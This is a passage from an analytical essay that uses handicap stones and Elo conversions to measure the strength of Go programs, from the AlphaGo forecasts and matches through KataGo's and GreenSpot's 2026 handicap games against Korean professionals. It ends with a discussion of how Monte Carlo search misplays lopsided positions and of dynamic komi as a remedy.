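Errors in the estimates matter as much as the choice of years. If Ishida was two-thirds of a stone weaker than his rank, as later ratings suggest, the January 2016 forecast moves to January 2017. If the 2008 and 2013 estimates are each off by one stone in opposite directions, the date could be anywhere from September 2014 to October 2018.

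The January 2016 forecast was also right for the wrong reason. It assumed that existing programs would keep improving at the same rate, but they did not, and a new program, AlphaGo, closed the remaining gap. Crazy Stone lost an even game to a 3-dan professional in June 2016. Zen did not win an even game against Cho Chikun until November, and it improved that year only after DeepMind had published AlphaGo's methods.

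Choosing the period from 2008 to 2013 today relies on hindsight. In March 2015, a forecaster had no good reason to leave out the two most recent years, and Brundage concedes that Yamashita would probably have predicted a later date after the slowdown. The sensible approach was to use the whole record and give a range. Over long periods, programs had gained between 0.4 and 1.25 stones a year, so the remaining 3.5 stones should have taken about three to nine years, which gives a date between the start of 2018 and the end of 2023. AlphaGo beat Lee almost two years before the start of that range.

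### The matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol

From 5 to 9 October 2015, AlphaGo played five formal even games against Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional who had won the previous three European championships. AlphaGo won all five, the first by 2.5 points and the others by resignation. They also played five informal games with shorter time limits, and Fan won two.

Fan, a 2p, counts as 6.7 on Wedd's scale. When Cho Chikun gave Crazy Stone three stones that March, the break-even level was 6.5, so beating Fan in an even game was only slightly harder than beating Cho with a three-stone handicap. The first even-game win against a professional therefore required a program only about 1.2 stones stronger than Crazy Stone.

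AlphaGo's 5–0 score against Fan Hui doesn't show how much stronger it was than him. A program with a 55% chance of winning each game would still win all five about 5% of the time. Lee Sedol looked at the games and thought he could give AlphaGo a handicap of one or two stones.

Lee, who had won 18 world titles, lost to an improved AlphaGo 4–1 in Seoul the following March. Four wins for every loss corresponds to a lead of 240 Elo points, or about one stone between professionals. If Lee counts as 9, AlphaGo was at about 10. Five games are too few to be sure, since AlphaGo would win four or more of them 19% of the time even if the two were equally strong.

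### AlphaGo's four-stone games

DeepMind also tested AlphaGo against other programs, with about five seconds per move. The single-machine version won 494 of 495 even games, a result too lopsided to show much about how far ahead it was. DeepMind then gave the opponents four handicap stones, and AlphaGo won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone, 86% against Zen and 99% against Pachi, a free program ranked 2 dan on KGS.

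These percentages can be converted into stones. Silver and colleagues treat 230 Elo points as roughly one amateur dan. A 77% winning rate is a lead of 210 Elo points, or 0.9 stones, on top of the 3.5 stones that a four-stone handicap is worth.

| Opponent | AlphaGo's wins with four stones given | Remaining Elo lead | Total gap in stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 77% | 210 | 4.4 |
| Zen | 86% | 315 | 4.9 |
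| Pachi | 99% | 798 | 7.0 |

The calculation assumes that White received no normal komi in the handicap games. If White kept the komi, four stones were worth only three, and each gap is half a stone smaller. The figure for Pachi is also less reliable than the others, because AlphaGo won 99% of those games, so even the four-stone results were close to saturation.

Handicap games separated three programs that AlphaGo had beaten almost every time in even games. But the gaps between programs don't fit the results against humans well. Crazy Stone's games from 2012 to 2015 put it at about 5.3, and adding the 4.4-stone gap would put the single-machine AlphaGo at 9.7, above an ordinary 9p. Yet DeepMind's ratings put this version about level with Fan Hui, who counts as 6.7. Fan's rating rests on very few games, and programs may play differently at five seconds a move than in a long match. Either way,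 adding a gap between two programs to a gap between a program and a human can produce an error of several stones.

DeepMind used handicaps again to measure AlphaGo's progress before the match with Lee. The Seoul version gave the October version three to four stones and won more than half the games, though DeepMind warned that ratings from games between versions of one program could mislead. Comparisons with Lee suggest a slightly smaller gain of two or three stones in five months. Lee estimated that the October version was one or two stones weaker than he was, and the March match put the Seoul version about one stone above him.

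### What the two networks added

AlphaGo still used Monte Carlo tree search. Its main additions were two kinds of neural network, a type of program that learns from examples by adjusting many internal numbers.

A policy network takes a position and gives each legal move a probability. DeepMind trained the first one on 30 million positions from games on KGS until it predicted the human player's next move 57.0% of the time. The best earlier result was 44.4%. During the search, AlphaGo adds a bonus to each move's estimated value, in proportion to

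P/(1 + N)

Here P is the network's probability for the move, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. At first, a move with a probability of 40% gets 40 times the bonus of a move with 1%. The bonuses are equal once the search has tried the 40% move 39 times and the 1% move not at all. The search therefore begins with moves a strong human might play, and turns to the others only if those do badly.

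A value network is a learned evaluation function, which estimates who will win from a given position without playing the game out. DeepMind first improved the policy network by having it play against earlier versions of itself, until it beat the original in more than 80% of games. This stronger network then played millions of games against itself, and the value network learned to predict the winners.

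DeepMind first trained a value network on whole human games, but it memorised the games instead of learning to judge positions, because consecutive positions differ by one stone but share the same final result. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind then trained on only one position from each of 30 million self-play games, and the errors were 0.226 on the training data and 0.234 on new positions. This network was nearly as accurate as estimating the result by playing many games to the end with the stronger policy network, and it needed 15,000 times less computation.

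AlphaGo combined the value network's estimate v with the result z of one fast simulated game:

V = (1 − λ)v + λz

The version of AlphaGo that gave equal weight (λ = 0.5) to its value network and to simulated games won at least 95% of its games against versions that used only one of the two. The version without simulated games was still stronger than every other Go program. Playing without search, the improved policy network won 85% of its games against Pachi, which ran 100,000 simulations for each move, while earlier networks had won 11%.

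### How much of the jump was hardware

The single-machine AlphaGo used 48 ordinary processors and 8 graphics processors, which are well suited to running neural networks. The version that beat Fan Hui used 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors. It won 77% of its games against the single-machine version, a lead of 210 Elo points. More than 20 times the hardware added about 0.9 stones of strength by DeepMind's conversion, much less than the 4.4 stones between the single-machine version and Crazy Stone.

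Brundage draws the opposite conclusion from a smaller version of AlphaGo. With 48 ordinary processors and one graphics processor, it was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, and perhaps no stronger than the newest Zen. This version was rated about 2200, while the largest version, with 280 graphics processors, was rated well over 3000. Brundage concludes that hardware alone took AlphaGo from amateur to professional strength, and that its advantage over other programs on equal hardware is unclear.

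Both comparisons are correct, but the one-processor version is a poor test of the method. AlphaGo depends on large networks that a single graphics processor can't easily run fast enough for the search. Most of the 800-point rise must have come from the first eight graphics processors, since the next 168 added only about 210 points. Crazy Stone used no graphics processors, and adding eight would have helped little without a program that could use them. The jump can't be divided neatly between the networks and the hardware because each made the other useful.

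Earlier programs had also gained less and less from additional hardware. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) collected experiments in which MoGo, Pachi and a weaker program played with different amounts of computation. Doubling the computation added roughly 100 Elo points at first, and less with each further doubling. Moving AlphaGo from one machine to many added under 50 points per doubling on average.

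AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress*, a summary of the study, attributes about half of progress in Go to hardware. That share depends on how many Elo points a stone is worth. If computers double in speed every two years and a doubling adds 100 Elo points, hardware contributes 50 points a year, which is half a stone around 1 dan but a quarter of a stone around 6 dan.

Thompson and colleagues looked for the same relationship across 104 results since 1990. They found that programs with ten times the computing power were on average 246 Elo points stronger, and that computing power accounted for 49% of the variation in strength. But the results were on average nearly 400 points away from their trend line, so computing power alone would not have usefully predicted AlphaGo's strength.

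Their points are probably not all Elo points. They inferred each program's rank from its opponent and handicap, then converted ranks into ratings on the European Go Federation (EGF) scale, where each rank spans 100 points. On that scale, 246 points is about two and a half stones, and their average progress of 84 points a year is about 0.8 stones a year, close to Grace's one stone a year. But they also give the leading human player 3,800 points and AlphaGo Zero, a later version, 5,135. These figures must come from other scales, because the EGF rates a 9-dan professional at 2,940.

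How much of AlphaGo's lead computing power can explain depends heavily on whether the lead is measured in stones or Elo points. AlphaGo's single-machine version was 4.4 stones, or about 1,000 Elo points, ahead of Crazy Stone. If ten times the computing power adds two and a half stones, AlphaGo would have needed about 60 times as much as Crazy Stone to explain this lead. If it instead adds 246 true Elo points, AlphaGo would have needed about 13,000 times as much. Eight graphics processors might supply 60 times the arithmetic of Crazy Stone's machine, but far less than 13,000 times.

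The study also can't easily separate the effect of more computing power from that of better methods, because later programs had both. Thompson and colleagues reply that engineers' experiments show that computing power improves performance. This is true for Go programs since 2006, but it doesn't show that the improvement is as large as their trend line suggests.

Brundage did use hardware to make one successful forecast. The day before the match with Lee, he took the relationship between AlphaGo's graphics processors and its rating at two seconds a move, and extrapolated it to about five minutes a move. This gave a rating of around 3500, roughly Lee's level, before counting any improvements to the program. Brundage concluded that AlphaGo had a very good chance of winning.

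### Was it a discontinuity?

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI progress, measures a sudden jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. It is mainly interested in jumps of ten years or more. The largest jump in its *Historic trends in chess AI* was equal to four years of progress and happened in 2008.

On the same measure, the best public Go programs were at about 5.5 in March 2015, and AlphaGo was at about 10 a year later, a rise of 4.5 stones.

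| Earlier rate of progress | Time 4.5 stones would have taken | AlphaGo's lead over the trend |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 stones a year (2008 to 2013) | 3.6 years | 2.6 years |
| 0.7 stones a year (1991 to 2015) | 6.2 years | 5.2 years |
| 0.3 stones a year at most (2012 to 2015) | 13.5 years or more | 12.5 years or more |

AlphaGo counts as a ten-year jump only at the slowest rate. The middle row, which uses the most evidence, gives a lead of about five years, a little more than the largest jump in chess.

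AlphaGo's jump looks larger when measured in Elo. Under the revised European formula, its one-year rise from 5.5 to 10 is worth about 1,100 points, compared with about 680 for Crazy Stone's rise over four and a half years from 2008 to 2013, even though Crazy Stone gained more in stones. The formula is unreliable near the top of its range, but the direction is clear because a stone is worth more Elo between stronger players.

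People did not choose stones as a measure afterwards to make AlphaGo look predictable. The Ing Foundation was using handicaps in 1985, and Grace published the figure of one stone a year in 2013. Grace also called progress in the Ing matches jumpy, because the winning handicap fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year but didn't change in another three. A rise of four or five stones in a year was therefore not completely new, although HandTalk's opponents in 1995 were children aged 9 or 10.

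Brundage argues that AlphaGo's advance was not sudden, since the project had more resources than other Go programs. DeepMind put 15 to 20 people on it, while one or two people wrote most of the leading programs. AlphaGo also had far more hardware and a large collection of human games. A trend based on small teams is a poor guide to what a large company can do, and game AI experts had agreed at a meeting a year or so earlier that a serious effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress. Other programs were improving too. Facebook's DarkForest had gained two or three dan in a few months with neural networks, and an experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan on KGS in January 2016.

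These points explain the jump well, but they don't make it smaller. To predict it, a forecaster in 2015 would have needed to know that DeepMind was making this effort and how many stones of strength it would add. The improvements in DarkForest and Zen do narrow the gap between AlphaGo and the next best program, perhaps by a stone or two.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, draws the opposite lesson in a passage quoted in Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*. He argues that AlphaGo broke the trend in performance with very little new technology, so a system with 19 of the 20 necessary ideas may be far less than 95% as capable as one with all 20. He uses this as evidence that AI in general could improve very suddenly.

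AlphaGo supports the first part of this argument. Tree search, neural networks and training on human games all existed before it, and programs using one or two of them were several stones weaker. Extending the argument to AI in general is harder to defend. According to Issawiki, the economist Robin Hanson replied that Go is a narrow task, where a single good idea can improve the whole result, while most economically important work needs many abilities at once. Computer Go was also a small field, so the first well-funded team had a lot of room for improvement.

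### Crossing the human range

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that programs took more than 30 years to go from the level of a human beginner to superhuman play. The start date is uncertain, but programs were better than beginners by 1987. Grace uses 2017 as the end date, when one version of AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, and a later version won 89 of 100 games against the first. If the odds of winning multiply across matchups, the later version would have been more likely than not to beat Ke as long as the earlier one had more than an 11% chance of beating him.

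Brundage, in contrast, suggests that humans occupy a fairly small band of possible skill, because hardware alone took AlphaGo from amateur to professional strength. The two claims are compatible because they concern different parts of the scale. On Wedd's scale, a 20 kyu and a 9p are about 28 stones apart, but a 1p and a 9p are less than three apart. A program improving by one stone a year would need decades to cross the whole range but under three years to cross the professional part. People who only asked whether programs could beat professionals would have seen a sudden change even if progress had been steady.

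A record of even games alone would have shown programs losing to a 9p both in 1997, when they were 13.5 stones weaker, and in 2014, when they were 3.5 stones weaker. The handicap record showed that programs had closed most of the gap and that a single large improvement could close the rest. But it couldn't include unpublished work, and DeepMind kept the match with Fan Hui secret until 27 January 2016. For almost four months, the best program in the public record was still one that received a four-stone handicap against a 9p.

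## Programs that give stones to professionals, 2017 to 2026

Soon after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, no-handicap games against humans stopped showing how strong the best programs were. Between 29 December 2016 and 4 January 2017, a new version of AlphaGo played 60 fast games against professionals on two Go servers, mostly under the name Master, and won them all. It beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, three times. One of its last opponents was Shin Jin-seo, a 16-year-old Korean professional.

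A player who wins 60 games out of 60 probably has at least a 95% chance of winning each one. A 95% chance corresponds to a lead of about 500 Elo points, or a little over two stones between professionals. But a lead of 1,000 or 2,000 points would produce the same score, so the result sets no upper limit on Master's strength.

The handicap scale can continue past this point if the human takes the stones. When the program gives the handicap, Wedd's formula changes sign:

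program's level = human's level + (n − ½)

A program that wins half its games while giving two stones is therefore about one and a half stones stronger than its opponent. The table lists the main public handicap matches and the even games played in the same events.

| Date | Program | Opponent | Stones given | Program's wins and losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | FineArt | Ke Jie | 2 | 1–0 |
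| December 2019 | HanDol | Lee Sedol | 2 | 1–1 |
| December 2019 | HanDol | Lee Sedol | none | 1–0 |
| April 2026 | GreenSpot | seven Korean professionals | 3 to 6 | 3–4 |
| July 2026 | KataGo | Shin Jin-seo | 2 | 1–2 |

### AlphaGo Master's three stones

In May 2017, Master beat Ke Jie 3–0 in even games in China. During the event, DeepMind announced that Master was three stones stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. Many people took this to mean Master could give a top professional three stones. DeepMind then clarified that the figure came from games between the two programs, and that Master had no such advantage over the best humans.

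The difference probably arises because versions of the same program have a lot in common. A newer version that has learned to avoid a mistake can punish the older version for it in game after game. Human professionals make different mistakes, which the newer version may be no better at punishing.

Wedd's scale gives another reason to doubt that Master was three stones stronger than the version that beat Lee. That version was at about level 10, so three more stones would put Master at 13, the rank Labelle's list gives for perfect play. But AlphaGo Zero beat Master in 89 of 100 games later that year, so Master was not perfect.

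The Elo ratings further exaggerated the gap between Master and the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee. DeepMind rated Master at 4,858 and the earlier version at 3,739, a difference of 1,119 points, which implies that Master should win more than 600 games for every loss. The gap would be almost five stones at DeepMind's earlier conversion of 230 points per stone, but DeepMind put it at three. A stone between programs at this level was therefore worth closer to 370 points.

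### Two stones for the best players

Tencent's program FineArt, which had beaten Ichiriki Ryo in 2017, gave Ke Jie two stones in January 2018 and won. Lee Sedol chose HanDol, a program by the Korean company NHN, for his farewell match in December 2019. He won the first game taking two stones, lost the second without a handicap, and lost the third taking two stones again. These three two-stone games are too few to show more than that the handicap was not absurdly large or small.

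A much larger set of games comes from Fox, a Chinese Go server where professionals can challenge FineArt at two stones. In an interview with Lantz in *go lives*, the Go teacher Nate Morse estimates that FineArt wins more than 90% of these games against an average professional and slightly less than 90% against the very best. The players have one minute per move, and Morse describes the games as casual.

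A 90% winning rate is a lead of about 380 Elo points on top of the handicap. At 230 points a stone, that is another 1.7 stones, so these professionals would need about 3.7 stones to win half their games. The opening post of a forum thread about a later event, *Code Name* (2026), similarly predicts a starting handicap of three or four stones, based on games KataGo played against a player named Nakane in 2024.

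### KataGo against Shin Jin-seo

Shin Jin-seo has been the top-ranked player for several years and leads the next strongest by roughly 120 rating points. In July 2026 he played KataGo three times in Seoul and received a two-stone handicap in every game.

IT之家's *韩国棋手申真谞再战围棋AI KataGo，受让两子扳平比分* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, gives the conditions for Shin Jin-seo's two-stone games against KataGo. KataGo ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards with 96 GB of memory in total and had to play each move within 20 seconds. Shin had five hours per game, plus one 30-second overtime period. The article doesn't name the neural network KataGo used, so nobody could repeat the test exactly from it.

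White received half a point of komi. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) values this handicap at about 17 points, and Morse at 18 or 18.5. antti's measurements with KataGo give 21 points. The computer analysis shown during the match put Shin 18.5 points ahead at the start and gave him a 99% chance of winning.

KataGo estimates winning chances from games against itself, so this 99% means that KataGo would almost never lose from Shin's position against an equal opponent. It was not a forecast for Shin, who was playing a stronger opponent, and the figure fell during the first game.

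On 17 July, KataGo played a strange approach to a corner on its second turn. According to Morse, Shin took this as a sign that KataGo would choose moves to exploit him rather than the best moves, and he defended too much. He then felt forced to attack too hard and started a fight in the centre. His estimated winning chance began to fall after move 70, and by move 102 KataGo was ahead. Shin resigned after 245 moves.

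*알파고 이후 10년, 다시 만나는 인공지능과 인간* (정, 2026) reports that Shin had worked for more than a month on his plan for the second game, on 19 July. He steered the lower right corner into the longest and best-known joseki of recent years, the "flying dagger" named after the Chinese professional Mi Yuting. A joseki is a standard corner sequence that gives both sides a fair result. This one lasted until move 53 and filled almost a quarter of the board. Shin's estimated winning chance was still 99% when it ended.

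The plan worked because KataGo could recover the 18.5 points only through Shin's mistakes. He made none in a sequence he had memorised from KataGo's own analysis, and a quarter of the board was then finished. KataGo chooses its moves without information about what its opponent has studied. Morse suggests that it evaluated the sequence as a very complicated fight in which an opponent would probably make mistakes. Memorising the sequence was an achievement, because even professionals who have studied it for years make mistakes in it against each other.

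By about move 160, Shin's lead had shrunk to 6 points. He then cut off a group of white stones in the centre, which raised the lead to 8 points but lowered his estimated winning chance from 99% to 98%, because the position had become more complicated. The estimate later fell to 89%. Shin said afterwards that for a while he had thought he was losing. He won by 4.5 points after 290 moves and 4 hours 50 minutes.

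The third game, on 21 July, was much quieter. KataGo tried a different opening, and Shin again avoided fights. At move 80 he began an attack along the top that gave him a large area in the centre. He won by 11.5 points after 221 moves, according to 천 (2026), in *신진서, 카타고에 최종국 완승…역전극으로 '인간 희망' 쐈다*.

Few people had expected Shin to win the match. According to a Korean report cited in 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), most of the Go world would have considered a single win a success. Shin received 250 million won, including playing fees, and a Genesis G90 car.

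### What three games measured

With two stones, Shin won two games for every loss, which is equivalent to a lead of 120 Elo points. If a stone is worth 200 points, his break-even handicap was about 1.4 stones, and KataGo was about 0.9 stones stronger than him under these conditions. But the 95% margin of error is about two stones either way.

The result is more useful for ruling out large gaps. If Shin had needed three stones for an even contest, he would have won each game about 24% of the time and at least two of the three about 15% of the time. If he had needed four, his chance of winning the match would have been about 2%.

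The final scores suggest a smaller gap than the results do. Shin started each game 18.5 points ahead. He finished 4.5 points ahead in the second game and 11.5 ahead in the third, so KataGo gained 14 points on him in the second and only 7 in the third. Morse notes that the third game would have been close even if Shin had played Black without komi or handicap stones, since Black's first move is worth about 7 points. But Morse doubts that Shin could have kept such a game close. Shin could not have played so safely without the extra stone, and the calculation leaves out the first game, in which he lost more than his entire 18.5-point lead.

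Morse also thinks that Shin read out sequences of moves better than KataGo in all three games. By this account, KataGo's advantage lies in judging the resulting positions. A human can follow two lines of play to the end without knowing which leaves him ahead by 9 points and which by 7, but KataGo usually evaluates the difference correctly. Shin's strategy left fewer choices of this kind to make.

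### Time as a second handicap

The two stones were only part of the handicap, because Shin also had much more thinking time than KataGo. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), a course on the three games, describes the stones and the time limits together as an attempt to give both sides roughly equal chances.

In the second game, each side made 145 moves. KataGo had 20 seconds per move, so it used at most 48 minutes. Shin used about four hours, or an average of 100 seconds per move. KataGo also had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking. If it could have used his time as well, it would have had about 120 seconds per move.

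AlphaGo's distributed version gained a little under 50 Elo points for each doubling of its hardware. By that rough guide, a sixfold increase (2.6 doublings) would have added at most 130 points, or about half a stone between professionals. KataGo may gain less, because its networks are already very strong with little search and four graphics cards can search a great many continuations in 20 seconds.

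The long time limit probably helped Shin more than the short one hurt KataGo. Morse's figures for FineArt imply that even the best professionals win only slightly more than 10% of two-stone games at one minute per move. If Shin had a 15% chance in each game, he would have won at least two out of three only about 6% of the time. FineArt and KataGo differ, and Shin is stronger than other top professionals, but neither difference seems large enough to explain the whole gap in results.

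Faster games weaken a modern program only slightly but its human opponent a great deal. In MoGo's 2008 games in Portland, fast games hurt the program more than the human. The same number of stones can therefore indicate a different gap in strength at one minute per move than at five hours per game.

According to Morse, the organisers plan to repeat the match every year with the top-ranked player of the day. The next one may again be at two stones, but with KataGo thinking on its opponent's time and using a special setting for handicap games, some features of which the organisers had turned down in 2026. If the human wins again, they may reduce the handicap to playing Black without komi. These matches would produce a valuable series of results, but if KataGo's settings change along with the handicap, the stones alone will not show whether the human or the program has improved.

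### The GreenSpot test

Three months before Shin's match, another event in Seoul tested a different program with much larger handicaps. In January, Code Name: BlueSpot Operations' *10 Years Since AlphaGo, Code Name* (2026) had announced a Go program called BlueSpot and a series of public handicap matches against leading professionals. A version called GreenSpot played in a preliminary test on 14 April.

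GreenSpot played seven games, each against a different Korean professional. The organisers didn't name the players, but their press release, *Beyond AlphaGo, Can AI Earn Trust Even in Human Context?* (PR Newswire, 2026), places them between 313th and 446th on the Go Ratings list of the world's professionals. White received no komi, and each player had five minutes and then three overtime periods of 30 seconds. GreenSpot ran on a single RTX 4090 graphics card.

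The handicap followed the up-and-down procedure in one-stone steps. The players also had good reason to try hard, because each could earn a bonus for winning in addition to a fee of 2 million won. The bonus was 1 million won for a win at six stones and doubled with each step down, reaching 16 million at two stones and 64 million in an even game.

A forum member, xela, found the games online and counted the results in the *Code Name* thread.

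| Handicap | Games | Professionals' wins | GreenSpot's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 stones | 1 | 0 | 1 (on time) |
| 4 stones | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 stones | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 stones | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Only one order of play fits both these results and the one-stone rule. The series must have started at five stones, where the professional lost, and then alternated between six and five. The professionals next won three games in a row, at six, five and four stones. The last professional ran out of time at three stones, so an eighth game would have been at four.

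If a stone is worth 200 Elo points, the best estimate of the break-even handicap from all seven games is 4.6 stones, with a 95% margin of error of about 1.5 stones. Leaving out the game in which one side ran out of time changes the estimate by about a tenth of a stone. The up-and-down procedure therefore estimated the handicap fairly well for such a short series.

Most Go programs learn by playing against themselves, so they learn which moves work against similar opponents. The organisers argue in their press release that the best move against such an opponent may not be the best against a human, who gets nervous and makes different mistakes. In their view, handicap games against professionals would show whether a program trained in another way can make progress "within human context". They also present public matches as a better basis for judging AI than companies' private claims.

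The argument about self-play is reasonable, but the test could not confirm it. Although GreenSpot's 4.6 stones look better than the 3.7 that FineArt's record suggests, the difference is well within the margin of error, and FineArt's opponents had more time. A fair comparison would have needed an ordinary program, such as KataGo, to play the same professionals under the same conditions. xela suggests that GreenSpot may have learned to play slightly inferior moves that make the position more confusing. If so, it could be better than other programs at giving handicaps to humans without being stronger in even games.

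### Why the two events gave different numbers

Shin's estimated break-even handicap against KataGo was 1.4 stones, while the professionals who played GreenSpot had one of 4.6. Most of this difference probably comes from the players and the time limits rather than from GreenSpot being stronger than KataGo.

| | KataGo's match | GreenSpot's test |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents | top-ranked player | ranked 313th to 446th |
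| Human's time | 5 hours, then 30 seconds a move | 5 minutes, then 30 seconds a move |
| Program's hardware | four RTX 3090 cards | one RTX 4090 card |
| Games | 3 | 7 |
| Estimated break-even handicap | 1.4 stones | 4.6 stones |

Wedd's formula can correct for the opponents' strength. Lian Xiao, who was fifth in the world in 2015, counted as about 10 on Wedd's scale after an adjustment for his current strength, so Shin should count as at least 10. The GreenSpot professionals came from around the middle of the profession, so they should count as about 7.7, which is halfway between 1p and 9p.

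KataGo's level is then 10 + 1.4 − 0.5, or 10.9, and GreenSpot's is 7.7 + 4.6 − 0.5, or 11.8. The difference between the two programs has shrunk from more than three stones to less than one. GreenSpot's opponents had very little time, which could easily account for the remaining difference. That difference is also smaller than the margins of error, so these results don't show which program is stronger.

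Two stones for Shin and nearly five for the GreenSpot professionals are therefore compatible readings of one scale.

### Perfect play as the end of the scale

Go has a highest possible level, because a perfect player would always get at least the best result that can be forced from a position. Nobody knows how to play perfectly on a full-size board, but even a perfect player could give a professional only a limited number of stones, because White can make up the handicap only through Black's mistakes.

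Long before AlphaGo, professionals expressed this limit as the number of stones they would need against God. In the *Code Name* thread, RobertJasiek remembers some professionals claiming they would always win with three stones, or possibly four. Another member, pajaro, credits a more careful version to Go Seigen, one of the greatest players of the twentieth century. He supposedly said that he would be unsure of the result with two stones, fairly sure of winning with three, and willing to bet his life on the game with four. Both members quote from memory, so the attribution to Go Seigen is uncertain. The sayings are also opinions from people who had never played anyone much stronger than themselves.

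Rating scales give a similar number, though on little more evidence. Labelle's figure of 13 dan is four stones above a 9p on Wedd's scale, and the European formula's limit of 3300 is 3.6 stones above a 9p's nominal rating. Neither scale is based on observations of perfect play, and the European limit is a constant in a formula that the EGF fitted to games between much weaker players.

A better way to think about the limit is to use KataGo's point values, which put three stones at about 35 points and four at about 51. Black makes 120 moves in a 240-move game, so a perfect player could give three stones only to someone who lost an average of 0.3 points per move, and four only to someone who lost more than 0.4. In the two games Shin won, he lost a net 7 and 14 points, after subtracting the points KataGo gave back through its own mistakes. A perfect player would give none back, so Shin would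 lose more, but he would have to lose at least two and a half times as much to need three stones.

The calculation assumes that Shin would make the same kinds of mistakes against any opponent, but a stronger player can create more difficult problems. A perfect player would not necessarily do so. White is losing from the start of a handicap game, and a perfect player who cared only about winning or losing would have no reason to prefer one losing move to another. It would need some idea of which moves a human is likely to answer badly. Lantz compares this with poker, where a player who never makes an exploitable move still wins less from a weak opponent than one who exploits that opponent's mistakes. The player who could give the largest handicap might therefore be one who knows humans well, and that handicap could be larger than the sayings suggest.

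KataGo is still some way from perfect. Morse describes a group of enthusiasts who look for positions in which it misjudges whether stones will live or die, so that its developers can train it on them. Husna and Müller (2025) compared its moves with perfect play in endgame puzzles small enough to solve exactly. David Wu, who created KataGo and still leads its development, continues to find improvements. A major release in 2026 added support for transformers, the type of neural network behind language models. According to the release notes, they are generally much stronger for the same amount of computation.

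If the estimates of 10.9 and 11.8 are roughly right and perfect play is at 13, the best programs have only one or two stones left to gain. But each of these numbers could be off by more than a stone. Either way, the scale will become less useful near the top, because a program can improve in many ways without gaining another full stone. Organisers could still measure some of this progress with a few points of komi, if they played enough games.

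### Why the result surprised people

The AI researcher Haoxing Du had believed KataGo was far ahead of any human and was very surprised that Shin needed only two stones. The belief seemed well founded, since AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016 and AlphaGo Zero beat that version of AlphaGo 100–0 the following year. In 2020, Wu thought KataGo was very likely much stronger than the version that had beaten Lee and probably stronger than AlphaGo Zero, and KataGo has kept training since.

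Other commentators misread the match in a different way. Shin would still have been a clear underdog in an even game, but PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, leaves out the two stones he received, so a reader might think that humans had caught up with programs.

Du's expectation partly reflects how large Elo gaps can look to someone used to human ratings. A score of 100–0 suggests a lead of at least 600 Elo points, but that is only about 1.6 stones if a stone between top programs is worth about 370 points, as DeepMind's figures for Master imply. At this level, a player who is one stone stronger wins almost every even game, so a small difference in stones produces a lopsided score.

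The result is still surprising after the conversion to stones. The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee was about one stone stronger than him, and Shin is at about the same level as that version in one set of ratings. If Master was three stones stronger than that version, and KataGo is at least as strong as Master, then KataGo should be three stones stronger than Shin. A two-stone handicap would make up for one and a half stones of that gap, leaving Shin about 300 Elo points behind. He would then win 15% of the games and have a 6% chance of winning the match.

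The weakest step in this chain is the assumption that a handicap between programs carries over to games against humans, which DeepMind warned about in 2017. If Master's three stones over the older program were worth only two against a human, Shin's chance of winning each game would rise to 36% and his chance of winning the match to about 30%. His extra time and preparation would raise both further. He also did not need the bizarre strategies that researchers have found by training programs specifically to defeat KataGo.

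Shin had also improved a lot since he lost to Master in January 2017. Professionals now study with programs like KataGo every day, and Shin learned his opening in the second game from KataGo's analysis. If the best human is now a stone stronger than in 2016, a program must have gained a stone just to give the same handicap. The distance in stones between the best program and the best human therefore understates how much programs have improved since then.

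## How handicap play distorts the reading

A program can get better at handicap games without getting better at even games. Converting a break-even handicap into a rank assumes that the two abilities improve together. They partly do, since a stronger program makes fewer mistakes in any position. But a handicap game starts with one side far ahead, and choosing good moves in such positions is a separate skill, for programs and for people.

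### Far ahead and far behind

MCTS programs choose the move that seems most likely to win, whatever the margin. In a lopsided position, nearly every move has almost the same chance of winning. *Standard Go Positions with AI Evaluations* lists a program's estimates for each handicap with a komi of half a point. Black is 59.9 points ahead with five stones and 107.3 points ahead with nine, and the chance of winning is 100% in both cases. With nine stones, Black could therefore waste 47 points without any visible change in the percentage.

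Suppose each extra point multiplies a side's odds of winning by about 1.1. A program compares a sound move with one that loses 3 points, and runs 1,000 simulations of each.

| Position | Sound move wins | Worse move wins | Chance of preferring the worse move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 50.0% | 42.6% | 0.04% |
| 60 points ahead | 99.75% | 99.67% | 36% |
| 60 points behind | 0.25% | 0.18% | 38% |

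In the level position, the sound move wins about 74 more simulations than the worse one, so random variation almost never leads the program to choose wrongly. With a 60-point lead, the program loses two or three simulations after the sound move and three or four after the worse one, so it chooses between them almost at random. It would need about 87,000 simulations of each move to choose as reliably as in the level position.

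Giving away 3 points does no harm if the lead is real. But the simulations may be wrong, for example because they count a group as safe when a strong opponent can kill it. By the time the error shows up in the simulations, the program may already have given away the points it needed.

A program that is far behind has a different problem. Suppose a crude trick wins 1% of its simulations, because the simulated opponent sometimes misses the answer, while the sound move wins 0.25%. The program prefers the trick, although a competent opponent will always answer it and come out further ahead. In the thesis *MCTS with Information Sharing*, Baudiš (2011), who wrote Pachi, contrasts this with strong human players, who wait patiently for mistakes when giving a large handicap. In a journal article on the same problem, Baudiš (2011) calls handicap stones "in some sense a disadvantage for the computer",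 even when the computer receives them.

### Dynamic komi

The usual remedy is dynamic komi, an imaginary komi that the program uses only in its own calculations, so the real score doesn't change. If a program is 60 points ahead and counts a simulation as a win only when it wins by more than 60 points, the sound move in the example again wins 50% of simulations and the worse one 42.6%.

Baudiš's simplest version, for a program that receives H handicap stones, charges it

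imaginary komi = 7 × H × (1 − m/200)

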